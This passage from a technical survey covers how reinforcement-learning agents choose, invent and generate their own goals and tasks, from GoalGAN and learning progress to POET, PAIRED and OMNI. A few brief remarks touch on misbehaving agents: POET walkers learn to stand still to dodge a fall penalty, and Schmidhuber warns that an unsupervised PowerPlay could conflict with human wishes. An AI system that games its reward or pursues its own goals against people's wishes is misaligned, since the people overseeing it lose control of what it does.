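where $S$, $A$ and $Z$ stand for states, actions and codes. The mutual information $I(S;Z)$ measures how much the state reveals about the code, so it is high when each skill leads to its own part of the world. The entropy $H[A \mid S]$ measures how varied the actions are when all the skills are pooled. The last term subtracts whatever the actions reveal about the code beyond what the state already shows. Two skills that grip a cup with different force, for example, should not count as different if the cup never moves. The expression simplifies to

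$$\mathcal{F} = H[Z] - H[Z \mid S] + H[A \mid S, Z]$$

The first term is constant because the algorithm draws every code equally often. Maximizing the other two favors codes that are easy to infer from the state, and skills that otherwise act as randomly as possible. This randomness pushes skills away from each other, because two erratic skills that stay close together would be hard to distinguish.

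In practice, the learning algorithm handles the randomness, and the agent receives the reward

$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct code and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing it. With four codes, $p(z)$ is 0.25. A state where the discriminator can only guess earns 0, and one where it is 90% sure of the right code earns $\log(0.9/0.25)$, or about 1.28.

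Eysenbach and colleagues tried this on simulated bodies with no task reward. A two-legged runner learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many curves, though never in a straight line. A skill code is an odd goal because it describes no outcome until training gives it one, and a person has to watch the skill to find out what it does. The set of learned skills can also lack useful ones. When the researchers had the runner imitate an expert, using the skill that the discriminator rated most likely given the expert's movements, it could imitate standing upright, flipping and falling on its face, but not a handstand.

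Designers can steer the set of possible goals by limiting the discriminator's input. Given only the ant's centre of mass, the discriminator can distinguish skills only by where the body goes, so the ant learns different ways of moving around. This made the skills more useful for a task in which the ant had to visit five points in order.

### Inventing goals by swapping words

With all these methods, the agent struggles to propose goals quite unlike its experience. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) uses language to get past this limit with an agent called IMAGINE. The agent controls a hand in a two-dimensional simulated world, where it can move around, grasp objects and make animals and plants grow by bringing them supplies. After each episode, a simulated caregiver describes what happened in phrases such as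 "grasp red lion". The agent adds these descriptions to its list of goals and uses them to train its own test for success, which the section on checking goals covers.

IMAGINE invents goals by swapping words in sentences it already knows. If two known sentences differ in only one word, it treats the two differing words as interchangeable. For example, "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" make "grasp" and "grow" interchangeable, so "grasp green tree" yields "grow green tree". Applied to every sentence the caregiver could say, this rule produced 136 new sentences. They included 56 of the 64 achievable goals that the researchers had withheld from the caregiver's descriptions. Most of the others were either garbled, like "go bottom top", or impossible, like "grow red lamp".

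Agents that practised their invented goals succeeded on 76% of attempts at the held-back goals, against 51% for agents that did not invent any. For example, the caregiver described animals growing, which requires either food or water, but never described plants growing, which requires water. At first, the agent brought plants food and water equally often. Once it started setting itself goals about plants, its learned test gave a reward only when the plant grew, and the agent began to favour water.

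IMAGINE's gains from invented goals depended on how the researchers set up the experiments. Its networks process each object separately with the same weights, which helps them generalize from one object to another. A policy network that took in the whole scene at once did not benefit from invented goals. Adding more nonsense sentences also removed the gain in success on the held-back goals, so a larger goal space does not always help.

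The remaining eight held-back goals all contained the word "flower", which the caregiver never used. Swapping words cannot introduce a new word, so those goals stayed outside the agent's goal space, even though its world contained flowers it could grasp. "Grow red lamp" has the opposite problem, because the agent can represent the goal but cannot achieve it in its world. IMAGINE tried anyway and brought supplies to the furniture, which Colas and colleagues compare to a child feeding a doll. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) describes IMAGINE's sentences as simplified and pattern-based, and the agent as not fully proficient in language.

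### Goals as programs

A program can express things that are awkward to put in a list of positions, such as an order of events or a condition that must hold throughout. In the study of invented games from the first section, Davidson and colleagues started from an existing language for planning problems and extended it whenever a player's game included something the language couldn't express. Each program specifies how to play and how to score, and some also specify how to set up the room or when the game ends. An interpreter runs the program on a recording of a player's actions and returns the score.

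Davidson and colleagues then built a generator for new games. They damaged copies of the human games at random and trained a scoring function on 89 features to score the originals higher. An evolutionary search altered and recombined game programs, keeping the best one for each combination of features such as throwing or stacking. A hundred people rated a sample of games without knowing which came from the generator. When a generated game had the same combination of features as a human one, the ratings showed no significant difference. When no human game had that combination, raters found the generated games less human-like, by about 1.4 points on a five-point scale, and less fun. The scoring function may also give typical games higher scores, since games with higher scores got lower ratings for creativity.

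This was a model of how people come up with goals, and the researchers leave training agents on such goals to future work. They also point out that some goals don't fit easily into this format. For example, it isn't clear how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program, and two people may understand that sentence as different goals.

Pourcel, Carta and colleagues (2024), in *Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL*, train a single agent on goals written as code. A language model writes each goal as a reward function, guided by estimates of how difficult and learnable the goal is. In preliminary experiments, a larger share of these goals were learnable than with an adapted version of OMNI-EPIC, an earlier system that also uses a language model to write tasks as code. In Pourcel and Carta's system, the language model does a job that engineers did for the joystick robot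 and a caregiver did for IMAGINE. But a reward function can only use data that the environment makes available, so if a simulator does not record whether a cup is dirty, no program can directly reward washing it.

### Aims and side effects

An agent can choose only goals that its encoding can represent, but its actions can also have effects outside those goals. The joystick robot often moved one object while practising with another, and it needed such accidents to discover the toy robot. Similarly, an arm whose goals involve only a ball and a box can still knock a glass off the table. It will never try to break the glass, but it also has no goal of keeping it intact.

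## Choosing which goal to practise next

An agent whose goals are sentences may have millions of goals but time to practise only a few thousand, so it needs a rule for picking the next one. The simplest rule is uniform sampling, which gives every goal the same chance. This wastes practice on impossible goals, where the agent never gets a reward to learn from, and on mastered goals, where one more success hardly changes the policy. If four kinds of goal are achievable and seven are impossible, only 36% of the agent's practice goes to goals it could learn. Hindsight relabelling recovers some of this loss, but it only teaches the agent about outcomes it already reaches.

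### Goals of intermediate difficulty

One remedy is to practise only goals that the agent sometimes reaches. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, defined this set as

$$\{\, g : 0.1 \le R^g(\pi) \le 0.9 \,\}$$

where $R^g(\pi)$ is the probability that the current policy $\pi$ reaches goal $g$ within the time limit. The lower bound ensures that the agent gets some reward, and the upper bound drops goals it has nearly mastered.

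GoalGAN trains a pair of competing neural networks to generate goals that the agent reaches with a success rate within a set range, since nobody can list these goals in advance. After each round of practice, the algorithm checks which of the attempted goals had a success rate in that range. One network, the discriminator, learns to tell those goals from the rest. The other, the generator, turns random numbers into new goals and learns to produce ones that the discriminator accepts. A third of the practice goals come from a store of earlier ones, so that the agent doesn't forget how to reach them.

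Florensa and colleagues tested GoalGAN on a simulated four-legged "ant" in a U-shaped maze, rewarded only for getting within half a unit of the goal. Choosing goals uniformly at random did very poorly because most were out of reach. GoalGAN learned faster than this and two earlier methods. Its goals moved along the maze as the ant improved, though only about 20% of them were in the intended range of difficulty at any time. In a simpler maze, a point agent's average success rate over all positions rose from 1.4% to 98% in 100 rounds.

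Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, raised two objections to choosing goals with an intermediate success rate. They argued that the right range of success rates depends heavily on the learner and its goals, though in Florensa's experiments results hardly changed for any lower bound under 0.25 and any upper bound over 0.75. Their second objection, which is harder to answer, is that an intermediate success rate doesn't guarantee improvement. If the goal is to make a tossed coin land heads up, the agent will succeed half the time however long it practises, so the goal will never leave the range. Florensa and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that some policy can reach every reachable goal reliably. That is reasonable for moving to a point in a maze, but less so for an agent that generates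 its own goals in a partly random world.

### Goals the agent has rarely reached

Another rule favours novelty. Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, wanted a robot to practise reaching every possible state, so that a person could later name any of them as a goal. They formalized this as maximizing

$$I(S;G) = H(G) - H(G \mid S)$$

where $G$ is the goal and $S$ the state in which the attempt ends. The entropy $H(G)$ is high when the goals are varied. The term $H(G \mid S)$ is low when the final state reveals which goal the agent was pursuing, as it does when the agent reaches its goals reliably.

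Choosing varied goals is difficult when they are camera images, because nearly all possible arrays of pixels are meaningless noise. Skew-Fit therefore draws its goals from states the agent has already visited and gives each state a weight

$$w(s) = q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad -1 \le \alpha < 0$$

where $q(s)$ is the probability that a generative model, trained on earlier states, gives to the state. Suppose that a robot has taken 100 pictures of a door, and the door is open in only 5 of them. Without weights, an open door would make up 5% of its goals. With $\alpha = -0.5$ it makes up about 19%, and with $\alpha = -1$ it makes up half. Practising with open-door goals produces more pictures of open doors, and the model then trains on those. Pong and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the goals eventually spread evenly over all the valid states.

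Skew-Fit was tested on a real robot arm with a camera but no reward from a person. The arm opened a door occasionally after three hours and almost every time after five and a half. The same system without Skew-Fit's weights began to open the door only after five hours. In a labyrinth for a simulated ant, Skew-Fit was the only method that made much progress. The other goal-setting methods, including a version of GoalGAN, mostly chose goals near the start.

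The weights do not depend on whether the agent succeeds, so it practises a position it mastered long ago as much as one it is still learning. A television showing random pictures would also keep producing rare states, although the agent could never make a particular picture reappear on purpose.

### Learning progress and the worked example

Learning progress addresses both problems. It applies Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement, described earlier for predictions, to the agent's success at its goals. Let $C(g)$ be the agent's success rate on goal $g$ over a window of recent attempts. *Absolute learning progress* is the difference between the present rate and an earlier one, ignoring the sign:

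$$\mathrm{ALP}(g) = \lvert C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{earlier}}(g) \rvert$$

Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, turned this into a sampling rule. With $N$ goals, the probability of practising goal $g$ is

$$p(g) = \varepsilon \cdot \frac{1}{N} + (1-\varepsilon)\cdot\frac{\mathrm{ALP}(g)}{\sum_{j}\mathrm{ALP}(g_j)}$$

so a fraction $\varepsilon$ of practice is uniform and the rest is proportional to progress. The table shows four goals with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Each goal gets 5% from the uniform part, and the goals share the other 80% according to their progress. The last column shows what would happen if only improvement counted.

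| Goal | Earlier success rate | Present success rate | Absolute progress | Share of practice | Share if only gains counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| C | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 55% | 85% |
| D | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 35% | 5% |

Goal A is mastered and goal B may be impossible, so the agent rarely practises either. But B may just be too hard for now, and the agent can only find that out by trying it occasionally. GoalGAN's range would also exclude A and B, but it would not distinguish C from D, or either of them from a goal whose success depends on a coin toss.

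Goal D shows why the formula ignores the sign. The goals share one neural network, so training on one can damage the skill for another. A falling success rate suggests that the agent could once do something and may need to practise it again. A rule that counted only gains would treat D like an impossible goal. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) also recommend ignoring the sign to researchers who model human curiosity.

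Taking absolute values also makes noise look like progress. If the agent's true success rate on a goal stays at 0.5 and each window contains 20 attempts, the two measured rates will differ by chance by about 0.13 on average, nearly as much as the real decline on goal D. Longer windows reduce the noise but make the estimate slower to react.

### Robots and walkers that follow their progress

CURIOUS controlled a simulated robot arm with two cubes in front of it. It could practise four kinds of achievable goal: reaching a point, pushing a cube, lifting a cube to a target and stacking the cubes. The algorithm used learning progress to pick a kind of goal, then drew a target for it at random. In 10% of episodes, it ran without the random variations it normally added to its actions, and it estimated learning progress from the success rates in these episodes. It also used learning progress to decide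 which kinds of goal to train on when it replayed past attempts.

The arm learned to reach first, then to push, then to lift and stack, although nobody had specified that order. At around 80,000 episodes in one run, its success at lifting dropped for no obvious reason. The drop raised its measured progress on lifting, so the arm practised lifting more. Colas and colleagues then tested recovery by shifting the arm's perception of one cube partway through training. CURIOUS regained 95% of its earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for an agent that picked kinds of goal at random. Colas and colleagues also added up to seven kinds of impossible goal, involving cubes that moved randomly out of reach, and CURIOUS's advantage over random choice grew as more were added. However, CURIOUS sometimes kept practising goals it had already mastered, because its averages lagged behind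 its skill.

CURIOUS requires engineers to sort goals into kinds. ALP-GMM, a method by Portelas and colleagues, removes that requirement for tasks with continuous settings. In their tests, a teaching algorithm picked tracks for a simulated walker, and each track had stumps with a certain height and spacing. After each attempt, the algorithm finds the most similar track the walker has tried before and takes the difference between the two scores as the progress. If the walker scored 40 on the new track and 10 on the earlier one, the progress is 30. The algorithm then fits a Gaussian mixture model, a set of overlapping bell-shaped regions, to the last 250 results. It picks 20% of tracks at random. For the rest, it picks a region with probability proportional to the region's average progress and draws a track from it.

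The standard two-legged walker mastered 39.6% of the test tracks with ALP-GMM and 18.2% with randomly chosen training tracks. When Portelas and colleagues raised the maximum stump height from 3 to 5, which made more tracks impossible, it mastered 34.3% and 12.6%. The advantage over random choice depended on the learner, as a large four-legged walker mastered nearly all the tracks with either method because most were within its ability.

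They also compared ALP-GMM with a handwritten curriculum that moved towards harder tracks as the walker improved. With the standard walker, the handwritten curriculum led for the first 10 million steps and then declined, because it stayed on the hardest tracks and the walker forgot the easier ones. With a short-legged walker, for which most tracks were impossible, the handwritten curriculum did better, at over 20% against ALP-GMM's 14.9%. Its designers knew where the few easy tracks were, while ALP-GMM had to find them.

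### MAGELLAN and goals written in language

Learning progress is harder to measure when goals are sentences. An agent that practises 25,000 goals over 500,000 episodes attempts each one only 20 times on average, too few to measure its progress on each reliably. Testing every goal once per 1,000 training episodes would take 25 test episodes for each training episode. A pretrained language model can't readily choose the goals instead, since Nachkov and colleagues concluded that such models are not designed to pick tasks of suitable difficulty.

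Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, trained a language model to predict its own success rate instead. The model reads a goal along with a description of the scene, and a small added network turns its internal representation of that text into a probability of success, $C_\theta(g)$, where $\theta$ stands for the estimator's weights. The estimator learns from the outcomes of the last 5,000 episodes by minimizing

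$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\, r \log C_\theta(g) + (1-r)\log(1 - C_\theta(g)) \,\big]$$

where $r$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the estimator gives a goal a 90% chance and the agent reaches it, the loss is 0.11. If the agent fails, the loss is 2.30, and training makes a larger correction. Language models tend to represent similar sentences in similar ways, so a correction for "grow carrot" also shifts the prediction for "grow tomato".

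To measure progress, MAGELLAN stores the last 100 versions of the estimator's weights and compares the newest with the oldest:

$$\mathrm{ALP}(g) = \lvert C_{\theta_t}(g) - C_{\theta_{t-N}}(g) \rvert$$

If the estimator's current weights predict a 0.60 chance of growing a tomato and its oldest stored weights predict 0.35, the progress on that goal is 0.25. This works even for a goal the agent has never tried, because both versions take the goal's text as input. The agent mixes uniform sampling with sampling in proportion to progress, and the uniform share falls from 100% at the start of training to 20%. The policy and the estimator are copies of the same model, each with its own small set of trainable weights.

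Gaven and colleagues built a text world called Little-Zoo to test this. Each goal combines an instruction with a scene of four objects. The agent may have to grasp an object, or grow a plant by bringing water to a seed. To grow a herbivore, it must first grow a plant and feed it to the animal. To grow a carnivore, it must grow a herbivore this way and feed it to the carnivore, which takes at least ten actions in total. The researchers drew 25,000 goals from a space of nearly 20 million. Of these, 80% are impossible, 16% involve grasping an object, 3.2% growing a plant, 0.7% growing a herbivore and 0.1% growing a carnivore. Some are obviously impossible, such as "grow desk". Recognising others as impossible requires an understanding of the world, such as growing a coyote in a scene that has a seed and a herbivore but no water.

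The researchers compared MAGELLAN with four ways of estimating progress. Two of them relied on groups of goals written by experts, with one group for the possible goals in each of four categories and a fifth for all the impossible goals.

| Method | How it estimates the success rate | Expert-defined groups | Extra test episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eval-ALP | Regular tests on every goal | No | Very many |
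| EK-Eval-ALP | Regular tests on a sample from each group | Yes | Many |
| Online-ALP | Past attempts at the same goal | No | None |
| EK-Online-ALP | Past attempts at any goal in the group | Yes | None |
| MAGELLAN | Prediction from the text of the goal | No | None |

In a first test on goal spaces of 25,000 to 100,000 goals, MAGELLAN's estimates were about as accurate as those of the methods that use expert-defined groups, and it needed no extra episodes. The researchers then trained a small language model (248 million parameters) for 500,000 episodes under MAGELLAN, Online-ALP, EK-Online-ALP and uniform sampling. They left out the two methods that need regular tests because of the extra episodes those tests require.

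MAGELLAN was the only method without expert-defined groups that reached a success rate of at least 90% in all four categories, but EK-Online-ALP, which uses such groups, learned faster. Gaven and colleagues attribute this to how the two methods explore. When choosing at random, MAGELLAN draws individual goals, four-fifths of which are impossible, while EK-Online-ALP draws a group, and only one of its five groups is impossible. A random draw lands on a carnivore goal once in a thousand tries under MAGELLAN and once in five under EK-Online-ALP.

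MAGELLAN's predicted success rates for goals the agent had never practised were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for EK-Online-ALP and 0.53 for Online-ALP, which assumes a success rate of zero for anything new. MAGELLAN did worst on unseen carnivore goals, where it was off by 0.30 and tended to overestimate the agent's success rate. Its internal representation of the goals had no visible structure at first, but by the end of training it grouped goals by category, and many of the impossible ones by the missing object, such as water. When the researchers froze the language model and trained only the added network, the agent never got past growing plants.

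Gaven and colleagues also replaced all the goals with new ones partway through training. If the agent was making progress on carnivores at that point, MAGELLAN continued with the new carnivore goals and did about as well as the method that used goal groups. If the agent was making no progress on anything, MAGELLAN had nothing to generalize from, and the method that used groups found new learnable goals sooner. They caution against applying these results to open-ended learning in the real world, because they used a small model in a controlled setting.

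### Whether people track learning progress

The idea of learning progress came partly from theories of human curiosity, but for years nobody had tested whether people use it. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) analysed data from 382 people who played an online game, guessing which of two foods a monster preferred. The monsters came from four families. One family followed a simple rule, another had an extra irrelevant feature, and a third required combining two features. In the fourth, the preferred food was random, so there was nothing to learn. After 15 compulsory rounds with each family, players had 250 rounds in which they could choose the family themselves. The researchers told one group to learn as much as possible for a test and gave the other group no such aim.

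Ten and colleagues then fitted each player's choices with a model in which the appeal of family $i$ at round $t$ was

$$U_{i,t} = w_{PC}\, PC_{i,t} + w_{LP}\, LP_{i,t}$$

Here $PC$ is the share of correct guesses in the last 15 rounds with that family, and $LP$ is the change between the earlier and later parts of those rounds. A model with both terms fitted better than a model with either one alone for 71% of players who expected a test and 74% of the others. Of the players who mainly followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought low success rates, partly because the latter group kept returning to the random family. Players who expected a test spent 37% of their rounds on the random family, against 23% for the others.

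These results suggest that people are sensitive to progress, but not that everyone seeks it. The average weight on progress was only slightly above zero and varied widely, so many players must have had negative weights. In line with the main result, *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found that 102 four-year-olds preferred activities that were newer and offered more progress. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) reports that current language models may not share these preferences.

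### When past progress is a poor guide

An agent should choose its next goal by how much practising that goal will improve its ability. Nobody can measure this in advance, so all these methods use recent progress as a proxy. The proxy fails most clearly when the agent has never succeeded, because two goals with a success rate of zero look identical even if one is just beyond the agent's ability and the other is impossible.

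*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) shows that choosing the goal with the greatest expected progress is best if every goal matters equally, practising one goal does not affect performance on the others, and practice does not change how quickly the agent can learn later. These conditions rarely hold, so the rule can choose badly even with a perfect forecast. In a survival game, for instance, collecting wood may be worth practising after progress on it has slowed, because the agent needs wood to make tools.

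One method combines a measure of the agent's progress with estimates from a language model, which is used once, before training. The model takes descriptions of the goals and the learner, then estimates which goals help with which others and which skills would indicate that the agent is ready for a given goal. The agent then practises a goal more often if it is progressing on that goal and the goal leads to something else it needs. It also reserves some practice for goals it seems ready to attempt.

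They tested this on 256 goals in Craftax, a game of exploration, crafting and survival. When one difficult goal was the target, the new method achieved these success rates after about 1.5 billion steps:

| Target goal | Absolute progress alone | With the language model's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Hold 64 pieces of wood | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

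An agent that practised only the target had a final success rate of zero on all three. When all 256 goals counted equally, choosing by absolute progress beat both uniform sampling and a rule that favoured intermediate difficulty. The language model's estimates mostly helped the agent learn sooner. They made a lasting difference only for an agent that could use skills it had learned for other goals, whose average success rate was 31.3% with the estimates and 25.5% without them. The method counts only the benefits of one goal for another, so it would miss a case where practising one skill damages another.

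*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) defines a different measure of progress for agents that adapt to each task. The measure compares the agents' performance after adapting, but the paper leaves testing it to future work.

A better forecast would still not measure whether a goal is worth achieving. Learning progress is calculated only from success rates, so a robot improving equally fast at stacking plates and at smashing them will practise both equally often. Pappalardo and colleagues weight each goal by its importance, but they set the weights themselves. To favour worthwhile goals without listing them by hand, a designer needs another source of judgement, such as a language model that rates which learnable tasks are interesting.

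## Generating new tasks and judging which are interesting

The methods in the last section choose goals from a space fixed in advance, such as positions in a maze or a set of 25,000 sentences. An agent with enough time will run out of new things to learn in such a space, so researchers have built systems that also generate the tasks, often with a new environment for each one.

### Searching for a task and its solution together

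Ordinary program search starts with a task and tries candidate solvers until one works. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, proposed searching for the task at the same time. Each candidate is a pair, made up of a new task $T_i$ and a modified version $s_i$ of the current solver $s_{i-1}$. The system accepts the first pair it finds that meets three conditions:

1. The old solver $s_{i-1}$ cannot solve $T_i$.
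2. The new solver $s_i$ can solve $T_i$.
3. The new solver can still solve every earlier task, $T_1$ to $T_{i-1}$.

Suppose a robot can push a ball to the left and to the right. "Push the ball forwards" is not a valid new task if the robot's solver can already do it. "Open the lid" may be valid, but the system will reject any change to the solver that lets the robot open the lid but stops it from pushing the ball left or right. A new task can also be an old one with a tighter limit on time or storage, so the system sometimes improves a skill instead of adding one.

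The search favours tasks that are quick to find, solve and check, so it might add trivial tasks forever, using a new part of the solver for each one so that old skills hardly need rechecking. Schmidhuber argued that finite storage prevents this. Once the solver is full, it can only learn more by using the same parts for several tasks. These shared parts also solve many tasks that the system has never tried, so those tasks no longer count as new. He therefore expected the easy tasks to run out, but he acknowledged that finding many of them could delay harder tasks with larger long-term benefits.

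Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012), in *First Experiments with PowerPlay*, ran PowerPlay on a recurrent neural network, which kept adding solutions to problems it had invented. None of PowerPlay's three conditions requires a task to be useful or harmless. Schmidhuber warned against running a general version unsupervised on networked computers, because its drive to solve more problems could conflict with what people want.

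### Obstacle courses that evolve with their walkers

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, gave up proof that old skills survive and kept a population of tasks instead. Each task is an obstacle course for a simulated two-legged walker, and a few numbers describe it, such as the height of the stumps, the width of the gaps and the roughness of the ground. POET starts with one flat course and one untrained walker, then repeats these steps:

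1. Pick courses whose walkers score at least 200, and make copies with small random changes, such as wider gaps.
2. Discard any copy on which its starting walker scores below 50 or above 300. This *minimal criterion* removes courses that are too hard or too easy for now. Among the rest, prefer those that differ most from earlier courses.
3. Train each walker on its own course.
4. Test the walkers on each other's courses, and replace a walker wherever another does better.

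The population holds 20 courses, and new ones replace the oldest. A walker solves a course if it reaches the end with a score of at least 230. A fall lowers the score by 100 points.

Wang and colleagues trained new walkers from scratch on three courses that POET had created and solved. The best scores from five runs on each were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to stop in front of obstacles, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. A curriculum that moved gradually from flat ground towards a chosen course often worked for the easier targets but fell well short of the harder ones with the same amount of training.

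When POET could not move walkers between courses, it solved none of the courses in its hardest category. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch, and a copy of it on a course with small stumps had to learn to stand up and jump. When POET moved that copy back to flat ground, it eventually scored 349, while the crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training. A person designing a curriculum for flat ground would probably not have included stumps.

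### Regret

POET needs someone to choose the scores of 50 and 300. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, wanted the difficulty to adjust itself. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks. An *adversary* builds a maze by placing the start, the goal and the walls. The *protagonist* is the agent that the researchers want to train, and the *antagonist* is another agent that attempts the same maze. The adversary's reward is the *regret*:

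$$\mathrm{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi^P, \pi^A) = U^{\theta}(\pi^A) - U^{\theta}(\pi^P)$$

where $\theta$ describes the maze, and $U^{\theta}(\pi^A)$ and $U^{\theta}(\pi^P)$ are the scores of the antagonist and the protagonist. The antagonist also receives the regret as its reward, while the protagonist receives its negative.

In this example, an agent scores 1 minus 0.01 for each step if it reaches the goal, and 0 if it fails. The last column shows the reward for a simpler adversary that only tries to make the protagonist fail.

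| Maze | Antagonist's score | Protagonist's score | Regret | Simpler adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No walls | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.90 |
| One wall with a gap | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Long winding corridor | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simpler adversary gets its highest reward by walling off the goal, which teaches the protagonist nothing. An adversary rewarded for regret gets nothing for that maze, because the antagonist fails too. Regret is highest in the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot, since a shorter route gives the antagonist a higher score. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the adversary is no longer rewarded for it and has to build a harder one.

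Strictly, regret compares the protagonist with the best possible agent, and the antagonist is only a substitute for that agent. If neither agent can solve a maze that has a solution, its estimated regret is zero, the same as for an impossible maze. Luck can also distort the estimate. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues subtracted the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score over several attempts. In a game where a coin toss decides whether the score is 0 or 1, the antagonist's best would usually be 1 and the protagonist's average about 0.5, so the estimated regret would stay near 0.5 however long they practised.

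In two mazes that people had designed and the agents had never seen, PAIRED's protagonists succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained with the simpler adversary succeeded in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random mazes never succeeded.

### Learnable tasks that nobody would care about

The minimal criterion, regret and learning progress all measure whether a task is at the right difficulty. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) give the example of an agent that could use such measures and spend its whole life rearranging silverware into slightly new patterns, which are learnable but almost never worth learning. They argue that formulas for novelty or diversity will not solve this, because an agent can satisfy them with endless superficial variations. They suggest using a language model as a *model of interestingness*, since such models learn from huge amounts of human writing,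 and people often write about what interests or bores them.

A few months earlier, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) had used a language model to suggest goals in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*. Their method, ELLM, gives the model a description of the agent's situation, asks what the agent might do next, and rewards the agent for doing it. An agent standing next to a tree might get a reward for cutting it down. Agents trained this way discovered more useful behaviours before they were given any task, and later learned specific tasks at least as well as the baseline agents. But ELLM does not consider what the agent has already mastered when it asks for suggestions.

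OMNI chooses tasks by both learning progress and interestingness. It gives every task a weight based on learning progress, then shows a language model the tasks the agent does well and asks which of the others are interesting. The prompt always includes an instruction to help the agent learn "as many interestingly different skills as possible". OMNI multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001. Suppose there are only two tasks, "collect 7 wood" with a weight of 0.3 and "make a stone pickaxe" with a weight of 0.1. By learning progress alone, collecting wood would get three-quarters of the practice. If the model labels it boring, its weight drops to 0.0003 and it gets about 0.3%.

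Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They chose 15 interesting tasks and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting a different number of the same item, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. They also used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, and a simulated kitchen with an unlimited number of possible tasks. In the kitchen, GPT-4 invented the tasks and wrote the tests for success. The table shows the median number of tasks the agent learned across ten runs. A task counts as learned once its success rate reaches 20%, or 60% in the kitchen.

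| Environment | Uniform sampling | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, the agent also learned more of the boring tasks with OMNI, although it hardly practised them. The model's choices worked almost as well as those of an oracle built for comparison. But the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were boring, and recognising "collect 7 wood" as a variation of "collect 6 wood" requires little judgment about what is interesting. In the kitchen experiments, the two other methods drew on random tasks, most of which were too difficult, so OMNI's advantage may come from easier tasks as much as from more interesting ones.

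### Writing the environment in code

OMNI changes only the task and keeps the world the same. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) has language models write the code for the world too. The system keeps an archive of tasks its robots have learned or failed. To make a new task, it picks an archived task at random, retrieves the ones most similar to it and asks a language model to describe the next learnable and interesting one. Another prompt turns the description into a Python program that sets up the simulated world, the reward and the conditions for ending an attempt. If the program doesn't compile, the model gets the error message and up to five tries to fix it.

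A language model then compares the new task with its nearest neighbours in the archive and discards it if it is not interestingly different. Otherwise a simulated robot trains on the task, starting from the policy for the most similar task that a robot has already learned. Separate code checks whether the robot succeeded. If it failed, the language model can change the reward or simplify the world a limited number of times before the task enters the archive as a failure.

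In one run, robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the interest check rejected 1. After the robots learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, they got a bridge with both. After a robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later platform tasks did not involve pushing. Faldor and colleagues also generated 200 tasks without training any robots, assuming that every task could be learned. Starting from three simple examples, these tasks came to include moving targets, buttons and levers, and deliveries.

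Removing the requests for interesting tasks and the interest check made the tasks less varied, as measured by how widely their descriptions and code spread across a map of text similarity. The full system also did better on a modified version of *ANNECS*, a measure of progress from *Enhanced POET* (2020), the successor to POET, that counts the new environments a system creates and solves. Faldor and colleagues changed it to count only tasks that a language model judged interesting. Because the same kind of model also chose the tasks, a rising score cannot show that people would find them interesting.

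Others soon used similar ideas. Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, gets each task from a language model, and newer training methods have a model write problems and then learn to solve them. Molinaro and colleagues point out that systems for automated scientific discovery now also rely on language models, rather than people, to judge what is interesting.

### Do models share human judgement?

Molinaro and colleagues tested this assumption with a game in which 175 people chose which of six potions to brew, worked out the recipes by trial and error, and then took a surprise test on all six. People usually explored the potions gradually and then rehearsed the recipes they had learned. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B outscored people during the game but did worse on the surprise test, because they kept brewing potions they had already mastered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred easy potions and did badly throughout.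 Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the human pattern, but its runs differed less from one another than people did. Asking models to reason step by step or to imitate a student changed little. These models date from 2025, though GPT-5.4 also differed from people when it played the original version on a screen.

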